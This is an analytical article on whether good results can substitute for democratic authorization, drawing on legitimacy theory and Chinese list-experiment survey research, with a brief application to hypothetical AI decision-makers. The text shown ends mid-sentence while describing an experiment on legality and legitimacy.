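# Performance legitimacy: whether good results can replace democratic authorization, for governments and for AI

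## What legitimacy is, and the argument that results can replace elections

Legitimacy is the right to rule, or people's belief that a ruler has that right. In a democracy it usually comes from elections that more than one side can win, in which citizens choose the officeholders or choose those who appoint and can remove them. Holding power on this basis is called democratic authorization. A government that relies on performance legitimacy instead claims the right to rule because it delivers economic growth, public order and working services. The term also covers the public's belief in that claim. China is the best-known current example, and the authoritarian governments of Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan made similar claims during their decades of fast growth. The question of whether results can replace elections now also arises for artificial intelligence. Nobody would have elected an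 AI system that made public decisions, so its defenders would have to justify its role by its results.

### Why rulers need belief as well as force

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined rule as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. This definition covers obedience from habit, affection, ideals or the expectation of gain. Weber thought these motives, even together, were too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, and concluded that rulers normally also need people to believe in their legitimacy. He had in mind the ruler's own staff as much as the general population, since rule is unstable when officials and soldiers serve only for pay. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he named material reward and social honour as the other two bonds between a ruler and his staff, and called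 the fear of losing them the decisive bond.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2012) argues in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* that a government needs most people to comply without working out each time whether they benefit. It can coerce people, which takes surveillance and punishment, or reward them, which takes money, but relying mainly on either would be oppressive, wasteful and not very effective. He adds an important qualification for performance legitimacy, which is that belief in legitimacy matters when a decision is unwelcome, since people who like a policy will go along with it anyway. People need stronger reasons to accept larger sacrifices.

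Weber classified systems of rule by why people believe they are legitimate. Legal authority rests on rules, and people obey the office. Traditional authority rests on long custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Weber treats results as part of charismatic authority rather than as a separate ground, because a charismatic leader has to keep proving his gift. If he goes long without success, and above all if his followers do not benefit, his authority will probably disappear. On this view, rule by results is conditional and insecure. A drought, a flood or a lost war could force the Chinese emperor, one of Weber's examples, into public penance and even abdication.

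Sociological legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right, whatever people believe. Weber studied only belief and deliberately left out moral judgement, even classing revered prophets with a man he suspected of being a swindler. People may sincerely believe that a tyrant has the right to rule, and a fairly elected government may face a public convinced that it stole the vote. *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) also distinguishes functional legitimacy, which concerns what legitimacy does for a government. A survey can measure whether people believe a government has the right to rule, but concluding that it has that right requires a further moral premise.

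### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf divided the arguments for a government's legitimacy into two types in 1970 and developed the division in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve citizens' problems. He took the terms from systems theory, in which the political scientist David Easton had described politics as a process that turns citizens' demands and support (the input) into government decisions (the output). Easton said little about how that happens. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third type, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output. She judged the process by whether it is efficient, whether citizens can get information about it, whether organised groups can get a hearing,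 and above all whether officeholders are accountable, meaning that they must explain their decisions to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. She also matched the three types to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input is government by and of the people, output is government for them, and she added government *with* the people for throughput.

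A block of forty flats needs a new roof. Input, throughput and output are all good if the owners elect a manager, the manager publishes three builders' quotes and answers questions about them, and the new roof keeps the rain out.

If only the output changes, the manager is still elected and the process is still open, but the roof leaks by winter. The owners can vote the manager out. If only the throughput changes, the elected manager gives the job to a cousin and shows nobody the quotes, but the cousin does excellent work. If only the input changes, the owners have no vote, because the company that built the block has kept the right to appoint the manager. The appointed manager publishes the quotes, takes questions and keeps the building dry, and many owners would be content. It is harder to say whether they would stay content if the manager doubled the service charge, or what they could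 do about it.

None of these standards is simple to apply. On the input side, as Scharpf (1998) observed, "the people" consists of groups with different preferences, so participation alone does not settle what a government should do. The government must either seek the widest possible agreement or follow a majority, which leaves some groups on the losing side. On the output side, somebody has to decide which problems count and when the government has solved them, and if the government decides both, it is judging its own performance.

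By Schmidt's account, Scharpf considers both input and output necessary, so he did not offer output as a substitute for input. His 2012 essay describes how representative democracy combines the two. Representatives act as trustees for the common interest, and voters can withdraw the mandate at the next election if they judge that the trustees have failed. A government that relies on performance legitimacy keeps the trusteeship but gives voters no way to withdraw it. The idea is old, however. Aristotle, as Scharpf reads him, judged governments mainly by whether they served the common good, thought that monarchies, aristocracies and democracies could all do so, and saw little reason to trust ordinary citizens more than kings or nobles to stay virtuous in office. Schmidt's third type of legitimacy does not easily replace the missing vote either, and she has argued that good process cannot make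 up for bad results.

### Support in good years and bad ones

Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, distinguishes specific from diffuse support. Specific support is approval of what a government currently delivers. Diffuse support is loyalty to the system because people think it proper, and it outlasts bad results, so a government can rely on it in a recession. A taxpayer who considers the present cabinet useless and votes against it, but still pays in full, shows diffuse support without specific support.

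*Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* tested, among other ideas, the claim that people acquire loyalty to the political system when young and that this loyalty then resists change in adulthood. Researchers questioned the same group of West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976 and found no support for the claim. Attitudes to the system responded to how satisfied people were, though the relationship was complex. A two-year study of one prosperous democracy cannot show how fast loyalty declines elsewhere, but the finding leaves room for the idea that results affect loyalty as well as momentary approval.

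The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset (1959), in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, used a similar distinction to explain which governments survive a crisis. He defined effectiveness as a system's actual performance, measured against what both most people and powerful groups such as the army expect of government. He defined legitimacy as the system's capacity to maintain the belief that its institutions are the proper ones for the society. Rating systems high or low on each gives four types.

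| | High effectiveness | Low effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **High legitimacy** | A: stable. The United States, Sweden and Britain | B: under strain, but likely to survive. The democracies that came through the 1930s |
| **Low legitimacy** | C: stable only while results last. Germany and Austria in the late 1920s | D: breaks down, unless force holds it up. Hungary and East Germany in the 1950s |

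Lipset's evidence comes from the Depression, when government effectiveness collapsed in many countries at about the same time. Countries whose governments had been both legitimate and effective became less effective but remained democracies. Germany and Austria had been governed reasonably well in the late 1920s, but large and powerful parts of their populations had never accepted the republics, and when results failed, both countries lost their freedom. Much of the German army, civil service and aristocracy had rejected the Weimar Republic because of its values and symbols rather than its record. Lipset concluded that an effective but illegitimate system, such as a well-governed colony, is less stable in the short run than a legitimate one that performs rather badly.

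Public support looks much the same in boxes A and C of this table during good years, when the economy grows, officials do their jobs, and most people report that they are satisfied. The difference between the two boxes shows only during a bad period.

Lipset had no independent measure of legitimacy and sometimes inferred it from the outcome it was supposed to explain. For example, he took the French collapse of 1940, and the wide support for the collaborationist government that followed, as proof that French democracy had ranked low on legitimacy all along. He also designed the scheme to explain the survival of democracies. Box D makes an exception for dictatorships that rule by force, so an unelected government's survival through a crisis is poor evidence that its citizens believe in it. Weber had similarly noted that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy if his guards share his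 interests and his subjects are helpless.

Still, Lipset described a route from C to A, which is the nearest thing in his account to a theory of performance legitimacy. He argued that effectiveness lasting over several generations may confer legitimacy on a system, and that in the modern world such effectiveness means chiefly constant economic development. In later work on new nations, quoted in a critical review by Lenzer (1964), he called effectiveness, particularly in the economy, "a basic condition for acquiring legitimacy in a new state", since people want both symbolic and tangible rewards for their support. But the 1959 article also says that even a reasonably effective government's legitimacy stays in question if newly active groups cannot get into politics when they begin to demand a say. Growth does not remove this obstacle, because economic development tends to create such groups.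 Lipset's example is imperial Germany, which kept first the middle class and then the workers out for long periods and drove many of them towards extreme doctrines.

### The argument from results

An AI decision-maker is an AI system whose output settles a public decision, as distinct from one that advises a human who decides. The case for accepting such systems without democratic authorization, on the strength of what results-based governments have achieved, has five steps. Together they make up the argument from results:

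1. Some governments without democratic authorization have broad public support.
2. That support is sincere.
3. Results produce it.
4. It would carry over to AI decision-makers that achieved equal results.
5. Such acceptance would justify their rule.

The steps form a chain, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Surveys can establish broad support fairly directly, provided independent researchers run them, sample the whole population and ask about the system of government as well as roads and schools. Satisfaction with roads and schools alone is specific support, which an unpopular regime can also have. This step of the argument fails if support is high only in the government's own polls, or only in favoured regions and classes. A government that holds elections it could lose is at best a mixed case, because part of its support may come from the vote.

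It is harder to establish that support is sincere. Weber remarked that whole groups may fake loyalty out of opportunism, and that others submit because they see no acceptable alternative. The modern term for such pretense is preference falsification, which means stating, in public or in a survey, a political view one does not hold, usually from fear or social pressure. Researchers can look for it with a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it. If the estimate is close to the share who express support when asked directly, the second step of the argument is stronger. If the estimate is much lower, the government has less support than it appeared to, but it may still have a majority even after losing twenty points. Sincere support can also rest on bad information, and protecting respondents' anonymity does not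 correct for a censored press.

Support for a government that delivers good results could also come from propaganda, national pride, tradition, the lack of any visible alternative, or co-optation, the practice of giving potential opponents posts, income or influence so that they gain from the regime's survival. Results are more likely to be the cause if support rises and falls with delivery, over time or between regions, while these other influences stay the same. However, if support falls as soon as results worsen, then results produced only specific support, which depends on continued delivery. If support does not fall, something other than recent results may be sustaining it. The best evidence for the argument would be an example of Lipset's slow route, in which a long run of success creates a belief in the system that then survives a bad decade. Observing this requires a government with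 a long record of success, a serious failure, and citizens free to withdraw their support.

The fourth step moves from governments to AI, and history can't settle it because no AI system has yet governed a country. Polls that ask whether people would like an AI to replace their politicians give weak evidence, since respondents must imagine both the system and its performance, and some are probably just expressing a low opinion of politicians. Experiments give stronger evidence when they hold the decision and its outcome fixed and vary only who decided. Equal acceptance of the human and the AI would support the step, while consistently lower acceptance of the AI would count against it, at least for the kind of decision tested. By Scharpf's reasoning, the most informative cases are decisions that go against the person judging them, such as a refused permit or a higher tax. It also matters whether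 elected officials could overrule the system or switch it off, because people who accept an AI on those terms are accepting a delegation of power, which is much less than giving up the vote.

The last step is a moral claim, so evidence bears on it only indirectly, for instance by showing whether people had free access to information when they formed their acceptance and could withdraw it later. Philosophers have proposed tests for when acceptance counts. A defender of the argument must also choose between two premises that are easy to confuse. If good results alone give a ruler the right to rule, then the surveys are irrelevant, and a hated government that performed well would have the right too. If acceptance gives the right, then results matter only as one of the causes of acceptance. A government that won the same acceptance through skilful propaganda would then seem to have an equal claim,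 unless the defender can say what is wrong with winning acceptance that way.

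## China: how much of the reported support is sincere

China provides the best-known evidence for the first two steps of the argument from results. Surveys have repeatedly found that about nine in ten people approve of the central government, which is most of the evidence required for the first step. Researchers disagree about how many of those who report approval are sincere.

### Answers to direct questions

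The longest independent series of surveys comes from the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at Harvard University. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020), whose title refers to the Chinese Communist Party, reports on eight waves of face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016 with more than 31,000 people in urban and rural areas. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), the researchers worked with a private Chinese polling company. They had little choice, because foreign firms may not run surveys in China directly and, as the Gazette also notes, the government scrutinises opinion polling heavily.

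Respondents rated four levels of government on a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4.

| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

The Harvard Gazette's article put satisfaction with the central government in 2016 at 95.5%, slightly above the figure in the study's table. Neither total shows that the share who were very satisfied fell from 45% in 2009 to under 32% in 2016, while more people chose the milder answer.

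Satisfaction drops at each level of government from Beijing down to the township. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Americans tend to show the reverse pattern and like their local leaders best. In 2003 more than half of the Chinese respondents were dissatisfied with their township government, and about half described local officials as all talk, so they were not too frightened to criticise anybody to an interviewer. But criticising a township official is much safer than criticising the national leadership, so the higher satisfaction with Beijing could mean that people like it better or that they are more careful about what they say about it.

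Other surveys found similar levels of support. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) cites two of them. In the 2015 Asian Barometer, 86.7% of respondents trusted the national government and 63.7% trusted local government. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% trusted the national government. The Ash Center asked about satisfaction with performance, which is specific support in Easton's sense. Trust is a broader attitude, but it still doesn't amount to believing that the Party has the right to rule.

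Newer evidence of this kind is scarce. In *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, Dong, Kafura and colleagues report a survey that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center ran between April and June 2025. Respondents were generally confident about the economy despite a property slump and slow consumer spending. Because the questions concerned the economy and international affairs, the answers cannot update the Ash Center's series on satisfaction with government.

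### Why hidden opposition can surface suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory of preference falsification to explain surprises such as the revolutions of 1989, when communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months after decades of apparent calm. In his model, each person has a private opinion of the government and chooses what opinion to express publicly. Pretending to support the government is uncomfortable, but opposing it openly is dangerous. The danger shrinks as more people join in, so each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before joining.

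In a hypothetical town of ten people, everyone privately dislikes the mayor. One person will say so whatever happens. Two will speak out once two others have, and the other seven are each waiting for a different number of people, from three to nine. At first only one person speaks out, and a pollster records 90% support for the mayor. Then one of the two people waiting for two others quarrels with the police and decides that one is enough. She speaks out, which prompts the other person who was waiting for two, then the person waiting for three, and so on until all ten have spoken out.

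The only change in this town was that one person became slightly angrier. Nobody could have predicted the result, because each person's threshold was private. If the five most reluctant people had sincerely liked the mayor, the protest would have stopped at five, although the pollster's first reading would still have been 90%. Jiang and Yang (2015) conclude in *Lying or Believing?* that a government whose popularity depends on intimidation is fragile however united the country looks, whereas one with real support can probably survive a severe shock.

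Kuran's model shows that near-unanimous public approval can coexist with widespread private opposition, but it cannot show that this opposition exists in China. The Chinese government's survival so far is consistent with both sincere support and hidden opposition, so distinguishing them requires a way to measure private opinion.

### How a list experiment works

The most common method is the list experiment. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000 (the numbers in this example are invented). People in the control group see three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", "I am a sports fan" and "I would rather live by the sea than in the mountains". They report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the treatment group see the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the government", and also report only how many they agree with.

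The control group agrees with 1.40 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.10. Chance decided who saw which list, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and the fourth statement must account for the difference:

2.10 − 1.40 = 0.70, or 70% support.

A person who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements they agree with. If these counts yield an estimate of 70% support for the government, and 92% of the same people say they support it when asked directly, the estimate of preference falsification is 22 percentage points.

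The price of this privacy is precision. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 in the control group and 0.9 in the treatment group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) ≈ 0.038.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the pollster can say only that support is between 62.5% and 77.5%. The direct question, which all 2,000 people answer, has a margin of error of just over one percentage point. Halving the margin of a list experiment takes four times as many respondents.

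The method also fails to hide some people's answers. A respondent who rejects all three harmless statements and dislikes the government would have to answer "none", which exposes him. If he says "one" to be safe, the estimate of support comes out too high. Researchers call this a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when the honest answer would be "all of them". It matters most when agreeing with the added statement is dangerous, as with "I would join a protest". To avoid both effects, researchers choose harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. Nicholson and Huang asked respondents how many groups on a list they trusted, and included drug users alongside neighbours, the police, and schoolmates or colleagues. No more than 5.5% of the control group gave either of the extreme answers.

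### What the Chinese list experiments found

Wenfang Tang ran the first Chinese study as part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample in person. The next studies recruited people online. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) asked about trust in national leaders. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) tested four standard questions about support for the regime and found falsification of 16 to 22 points on each. Nicholson and Huang report that in the version published in 2019, the gap for confidence in the central government was 25 points.

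Nicholson and Huang ran their own survey of 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018. The legislature had removed the two-term limit on the presidency in March, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely, and the survey covered this change as well as trust. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. Hickel's *Support for government in China* presents their results alongside the earlier ones. The largest and most recently published list experiment is in *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), which uses answers from 12,156 people interviewed in person in 2015. The list covered trust in doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and half the respondents got a version that added county or district officials.

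| Study | Sample | Attitude | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | In person, national, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | Trust in national leaders | about 90% | 62% | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Confidence in national government | about 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
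| | | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| | | Support for ending the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Support for Xi's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% | nearly 30 |
| | | Government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% | 25–30 |
| | | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |
| Li and colleagues | In person, national, 2015 | Trust in county officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |

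Sampling error could explain much of the disagreement between estimates of support for the central government. Nicholson and Huang's 76.7% has a confidence interval from 56.3% to 97.0%, which includes both Tang's 88% and the 62% of Li, Shi and Zhu. It also includes their own direct figure of 90.4%, so this comparison cannot rule out that everyone answered truthfully. Their result on the term limit is stronger evidence that some people hid their views, because its interval ends at 56.5%, a little below the direct figure.

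Carter, Carter and Schick think that Tang's design made falsification hard to detect. An outsider could check some of his harmless items, such as going to a sports match every week, and floor and ceiling effects further reduced anonymity. Interviewers in the field have also seen respondents count the items on their fingers. These complaints are reasonable, but an interviewer's presence does not make the method useless. Li and colleagues also interviewed people face to face and found a substantial gap.

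The online studies have a different weakness because internet panels contain too many young and educated people. Robinson and Tannenberg found that self-censorship was highest among the wealthy, the young, women and city-dwellers, so an unweighted online sample would exaggerate falsification in the country as a whole. Nicholson and Huang weighted their results to match the population of active internet users, which may be why they found a smaller gap. Carter, Carter and Schick used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province, and still found a large gap. They found no consistent difference between rich and poor or between town and country. But all their respondents were internet users, and people aged 65 to 75 made up only 1.6% of the second survey, compared with 10% in the census.

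The choice of statement matters at least as much as the sample. In Carter, Carter and Schick's surveys, the lowest figure for national politics, just over 50%, is for the claim that China's system of government is better than any other the respondent can think of. A citizen could be loyal and still reject that claim. The three researchers instead suggest that support was lower on the less pointed statements because fear was still inflating the answers about Xi, since they expected people to be most guarded when he was named. Both explanations fit the numbers, but only the second implies that the 65–70% support for Xi is too high.

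Public opinion may also have changed between the surveys. Nicholson and Huang suggest that sincere trust fell somewhat between 2012–13 and 2018, and that the question became more sensitive. But comparing two small experiments with different designs provides only weak evidence of a trend. The level of trust reported in direct answers stayed constant, but this doesn't show whether sincere trust fell, because falsification could have hidden the decline.

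### Reasons to think that lists understate support

Carter, Carter and Schick call their estimates an upper bound, because respondents who fear online surveillance may give a safe answer even to a list. This would follow if fear were the only source of error, but list experiments also require respondents to count, and people often miscount.

Suppose that 90% of a population sincerely supports the government, and that a quarter of respondents (an invented figure) skim the list and give the same number whichever version they see. These people add nothing to the difference between the two groups, so the estimate of support is three quarters of 90%, or 67.5%, even though nobody has lied. Careless respondents who pick one of the available numbers at random have a smaller effect, but they too pull a very high figure down towards 50%.

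Carter, Carter and Schick checked for carelessness by asking about three harmless matters directly and later repeating them as a list. About half of their respondents gave inconsistent answers, a worrying share, but the results stayed much the same when the researchers removed these people. Carelessness may therefore explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The best-known comparison is with Russia, where Frye and colleagues (2017) found that 87% of people supported Vladimir Putin when asked directly and roughly 80% did in a list experiment. They concluded that his popularity was largely real. Carter, Carter and Schick contrast this small gap with the Chinese one. In 2023, however, Frye and colleagues warned that list experiments may deflate trust in Putin and so exaggerate falsification. If so, a large gap in China is weaker evidence of fear than it appears. Li and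 colleagues discuss this warning and also cite a US study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) in which list experiments made the opposite error, detecting less misreporting than other indirect methods did. Researchers therefore can't assume that list experiments always err in the same direction.

People can misreport their support for reasons other than fear of the state. Nicholson and Huang gave their respondents a short test of self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to make a good impression. High self-monitors exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that people express approval of Beijing partly out of politeness. Haohan Chen (2021), in *Reputational Self-Censorship*, studied the question-and-answer site Zhihu and argues that fear of other citizens' disapproval also leads people to withhold their political views. This conformity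 still makes survey answers unreliable, but it may be less dangerous to the government than fear, because people who approve out of politeness may have no grievance to protest about.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) measures self-censorship by comparing how often people in different countries skip questions about their regime. People in many authoritarian countries skip them no more often than people in democracies do. The questions may therefore not be very sensitive there, which casts doubt on the idea that citizens of autocracies generally feign support. China is an exception, with consistently high rates of skipping. Such self-censorship was more common where the head of government faces no electoral competition. But Li and colleagues point out that people may also skip a question because they do not understand it. In the Chinese studies they review, poorer and less educated people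 tended to skip sensitive questions, while richer and better educated people answered them and were more likely to falsify their answers.

### The Shanghai purge of 2006

Jiang and Yang found evidence of falsification that does not depend on respondents' ability to count. On 24 September 2006 the Party leadership dismissed Chen Liangyu, who ran Shanghai as its Party secretary and sat on the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. State television announced a corruption investigation the next evening. Chen had been popular in the city, and most foreign media attributed his fall to a power struggle between the national leader, Hu Jintao, and a rival faction from Shanghai.

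By coincidence, interviewers for the Chinese General Social Survey were already working in Shanghai. They spoke to 119 people before the announcement and 281 after it. Jiang and Yang compared the change in Shanghai with the change over the same weeks in eleven other provinces. This removes the effect of any event that affected the whole country equally.

Jiang and Yang sorted the questions into two kinds. Three were openly political, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. The other three revealed attitudes less obviously, by asking how happy respondents were, whether the courts always side with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the last ten years. People who believed the corruption charge should have become happier and more inclined to name officials as the group that gained most, while those who saw a political purge should have become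 unhappier and more cynical about the courts. To check the sorting, Jiang and Yang asked an online sample in 2013 to rate the questions, and the sample judged the three political ones more sensitive.

After the announcement, openly expressed support in Shanghai rose by about 35% of a standard deviation relative to the other provinces. The indirect measure of support fell by 50 to 60%. Happiness alone dropped by about half a standard deviation. Together, these changes suggest that people became both more critical and more careful to sound loyal. Two other findings support this interpretation. Expressed support after the purge was higher when the interviewer was older, and Jiang and Yang argue that respondents could more easily mistake an older person for an agent of the state. The previous year's survey showed no similar fall in happiness in late September.

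The gaps between reported and real support were largest among the wealthy, the highly educated, daily internet users and state employees. Jiang and Yang explain this by arguing that people overstate their support only if they have both access to information that contradicts the official account and something to lose. Private-sector employees met only one of these conditions, and they did not hide the sharp fall in their real support.

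The study's weakness is its measure of private opinion. Unhappiness at the loss of a popular local leader is not the same as opposition to the regime, and the comparison rests on only 119 interviews from before the purge. The study also can't be used to estimate what share of Chinese citizens falsify their opinions in an ordinary month. It does show that falsification can grow within days when politics becomes dangerous, so a survey in a tense period may record more support just when there is less. By the spring of 2007, however, stated trust in the central government and the Party had fallen in Shanghai, relative to the rest of China, by about 5 to 7% of the scale. Jiang and Yang interpret this as a sign that the resentment had lasted and people had become less afraid to express it.

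### When falsification distorts comparisons

The third step of the argument from results, that results produce the support, rests on comparisons in which people who receive better services report more support. A government's defender could rely on these comparisons without knowing the exact level of support, provided that everybody exaggerates by the same amount. Li and colleagues show that the comparisons are unreliable if some groups exaggerate more than others.

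In a hypothetical county, 25% of villagers with a state pension sincerely trust county officials, and so do 25% of those without one. The pensioners exaggerate their trust by 15 points, perhaps because they have a benefit to lose, and the others by 5. A direct question then shows 40% trust among pensioners and 30% among the rest, and a researcher concludes that pensions raised trust by ten points when they had no effect. If the villagers without pensions exaggerated more, the error would run the other way. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction of the error can't be predicted, because earlier studies disagree about which groups falsify their answers.

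They tested this on health insurance, pension insurance and a rural pension scheme. In a large 2014 survey that asked about trust directly, people in each programme appeared to trust county officials more, as earlier studies had found. In the 2015 list experiment, the estimated differences in trust were close to zero or negative, and none was statistically significant. Higher household income, which should raise trust if growth creates support, was associated with lower trust in the list data.

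The main reason for caution is that the direct and list answers came from different surveys a year apart. The direct survey also used a scale from 0 to 10, and the 37.8% in the table above depends on counting 6 or more as trust, so the 14.4-point gap is only a rough measure of falsification. Li and colleagues limited the comparison to 74 prefectures that both surveys covered and tried other cut-off points, with similar results for most of the relationships. They also found that some methods of analysing direct answers gave estimates for the rural pension close to the list result. One of these methods follows the same people over time and assumes that each person exaggerates by a constant amount, an assumption that can fail, as the Shanghai purge shows.

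These findings concern county officials, and citizens who receive a pension may credit Beijing instead, so results may still affect support for the central government. But the findings weaken the evidence that results create support. This includes the Ash Center's finding that satisfaction is higher where local governments spend more on education, health and welfare, because it also relies on answers to direct questions.

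### How much sincere support the evidence allows

List-experiment estimates of trust in the central government and its leaders range from 62% to 88%. The highest comes from a list that may not have concealed individual answers well enough, and the lowest from an online sample that may have included too many people inclined to censor themselves. Any of the estimates could also be too low because of counting errors or too high because of lingering fear. Together, they are consistent with sincere trust anywhere from about 60% to the high eighties. The middle of that range, around 70 to 75%, is only a reasonable guess.

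A sincere majority is therefore likely, which is enough to support a modest form of the second step in the argument from results. Nicholson and Huang provide further evidence for it. Their respondents used the list to express doubts about ending the term limit, which showed no evidence of majority support. This suggests that they would also have used it to express distrust of the central government if most of them had felt any. The near-unanimous support in direct surveys is much less likely to be sincere. If sincere support is 65% and stated support is 92%, more than a quarter of those who claim to support the government are pretending.

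Support is lower, or at least less certain, for other things that a defender of the regime might cite. In 2020, about half of respondents sincerely thought China's system of government was the best they could think of. Of these statements, that one comes closest to expressing diffuse support. Estimates for local government range from 23% who trust county officials to 67% who trust their local government to do what is right, which reflects differences in both questions and samples. All these figures date from 2020 or earlier.

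## China: what the support rests on besides results

Most Chinese citizens probably support the central government sincerely, but sincere support can have many causes. The third step of the argument from results is the claim that this support comes from the government's performance. Even support that comes from performance may not amount to legitimacy because, as Elizabeth Perry notes in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, approving of leaders and their programmes is not the same as granting the regime a moral right to rule.

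The Communist Party originally based its claim to rule on revolution. RAND's *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army* attributes the Party's early authority to revolutionary charisma, and links it to the determination with which Chinese soldiers fought better-equipped American-led forces in the Korean War. The disasters of the following decades eroded that authority, and RAND thinks its loss of credibility by the late 1970s contributed to the army's poor performance against Vietnam in 1979. Deng Xiaoping then began to base the Party's claim on prosperity.

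### Zhao Dingxin's theory and its warning

In *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao distinguishes three types of legitimacy. Ideological legitimacy comes from the values a state upholds, procedural legitimacy from recognised processes such as regular competitive elections, and performance legitimacy from the state's capacity to provide public goods. Hearn (2018), in *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao's The Confucian-Legalist State*, explains that Zhao recombined Weber's categories to make the first two and added performance as a separate category. The types are simplified models, and a real government can draw on all three.

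Zhao argues that ideology kept the Party's legitimacy high under Mao Zedong, even though Mao's programmes brought economic disaster. By the mid-1980s most urban Chinese had stopped believing in communism, so the government depended more heavily on performance. In a 2009 article quoted in The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*, Zhao warned that this dependence is unstable because it involves concrete promises, and "will trigger immediate political crisis when the promises are unfulfilled". People can check a promise of higher incomes against next year's wages, whereas believers in an ideology may wait decades for the rewards it promises.

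Success can also make a government's task harder by raising citizens' expectations. Eaton and Hasmath (2020), in *Economic Legitimation in a New Era*, report earlier research suggesting that growth and rising incomes alone cannot legitimise an autocracy for long, partly because citizens keep changing the standard by which they judge these gains. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, which doubles incomes roughly every seven years. At 5%, still fast by international standards, doubling takes about fourteen years. A household used to the faster rate may be disappointed by the slower one, even though it is better off every year.

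However, fear of failure can also improve a government's performance. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, which Zhao wrote with Hongxing Yang, attributes much of China's success to the state's ability to change course when its policies have bad side effects. The government has to do this quickly because its legitimacy depends mainly on performance, and it can because it has a great deal of autonomy from social groups. This makes the theory harder to test, since a crisis after a failure would confirm Zhao's warning, but a quick policy change that prevented the crisis would also fit his account of why the system works.

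### Services, growth and honest officials

Some evidence does suggest that results matter. *Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China* (Dickson, Landry and colleagues, 2016) compared the provision of public goods across urban China and found more support for the regime where provision was better. Like most such studies, it relied on direct survey questions, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies of pensions and health insurance.

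A related problem is that a cheerful respondent may praise both the economy and the government, which makes it look as if one opinion caused the other. *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* (Birney 2017) reduced this problem by using facts as well as opinions. The facts included official county growth rates, whether people had lacked food or medical care, and whether they had seen information about health insurance. The paper drew on a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 places across China.

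Birney found that performance helped explain trust in provincial and central leaders, but found no evidence that it directly increased trust in neighbourhood leaders. People who knew about the new national social policies trusted the central government more. This supports the third step of the argument from results at the central level, which matters most to that argument.

Procedure mattered more in the neighbourhood. Predicted trust in neighbourhood leaders was halfway between "not much" and "relatively" where officials allowed no residents to take part in nominating candidates for local elections, and above "relatively" where nominations were most open. Leaders may allow open elections only where they are already popular. Provinces that introduced village elections earlier had better systems for running them, so Birney also used these differences in timing to address that possibility,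 and the result held.

Twenty-three per cent of respondents had experienced corruption themselves, had family or close friends who had, or knew of corrupt township leaders. This exposure reduced trust in neighbourhood leaders, and reduced trust in provincial leaders by about half as much, although few of these people would ever have dealt with a provincial official. It had no clear effect on trust in the central leadership. A separate study by Li and Mayraz, which Birney cites, found that the government's economic stimulus of the late 2000s increased trust in local leaders, but that the accompanying corruption offset part of the gain.

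These findings leave open whether fair procedure would also increase support for Beijing. This is hard to test because ordinary people rarely deal with the central government, and it has made few procedural reforms visible enough for a survey to detect their effects. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) therefore used invented cases in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* They asked 1,040 urban internet users to read about an unnamed country that censored online speech, reviewed films, supervised street vendors and restricted fireworks. They varied how officials applied these controls but kept the outcomes, such as the share of posts censored or films banned, the same in every version of a case.

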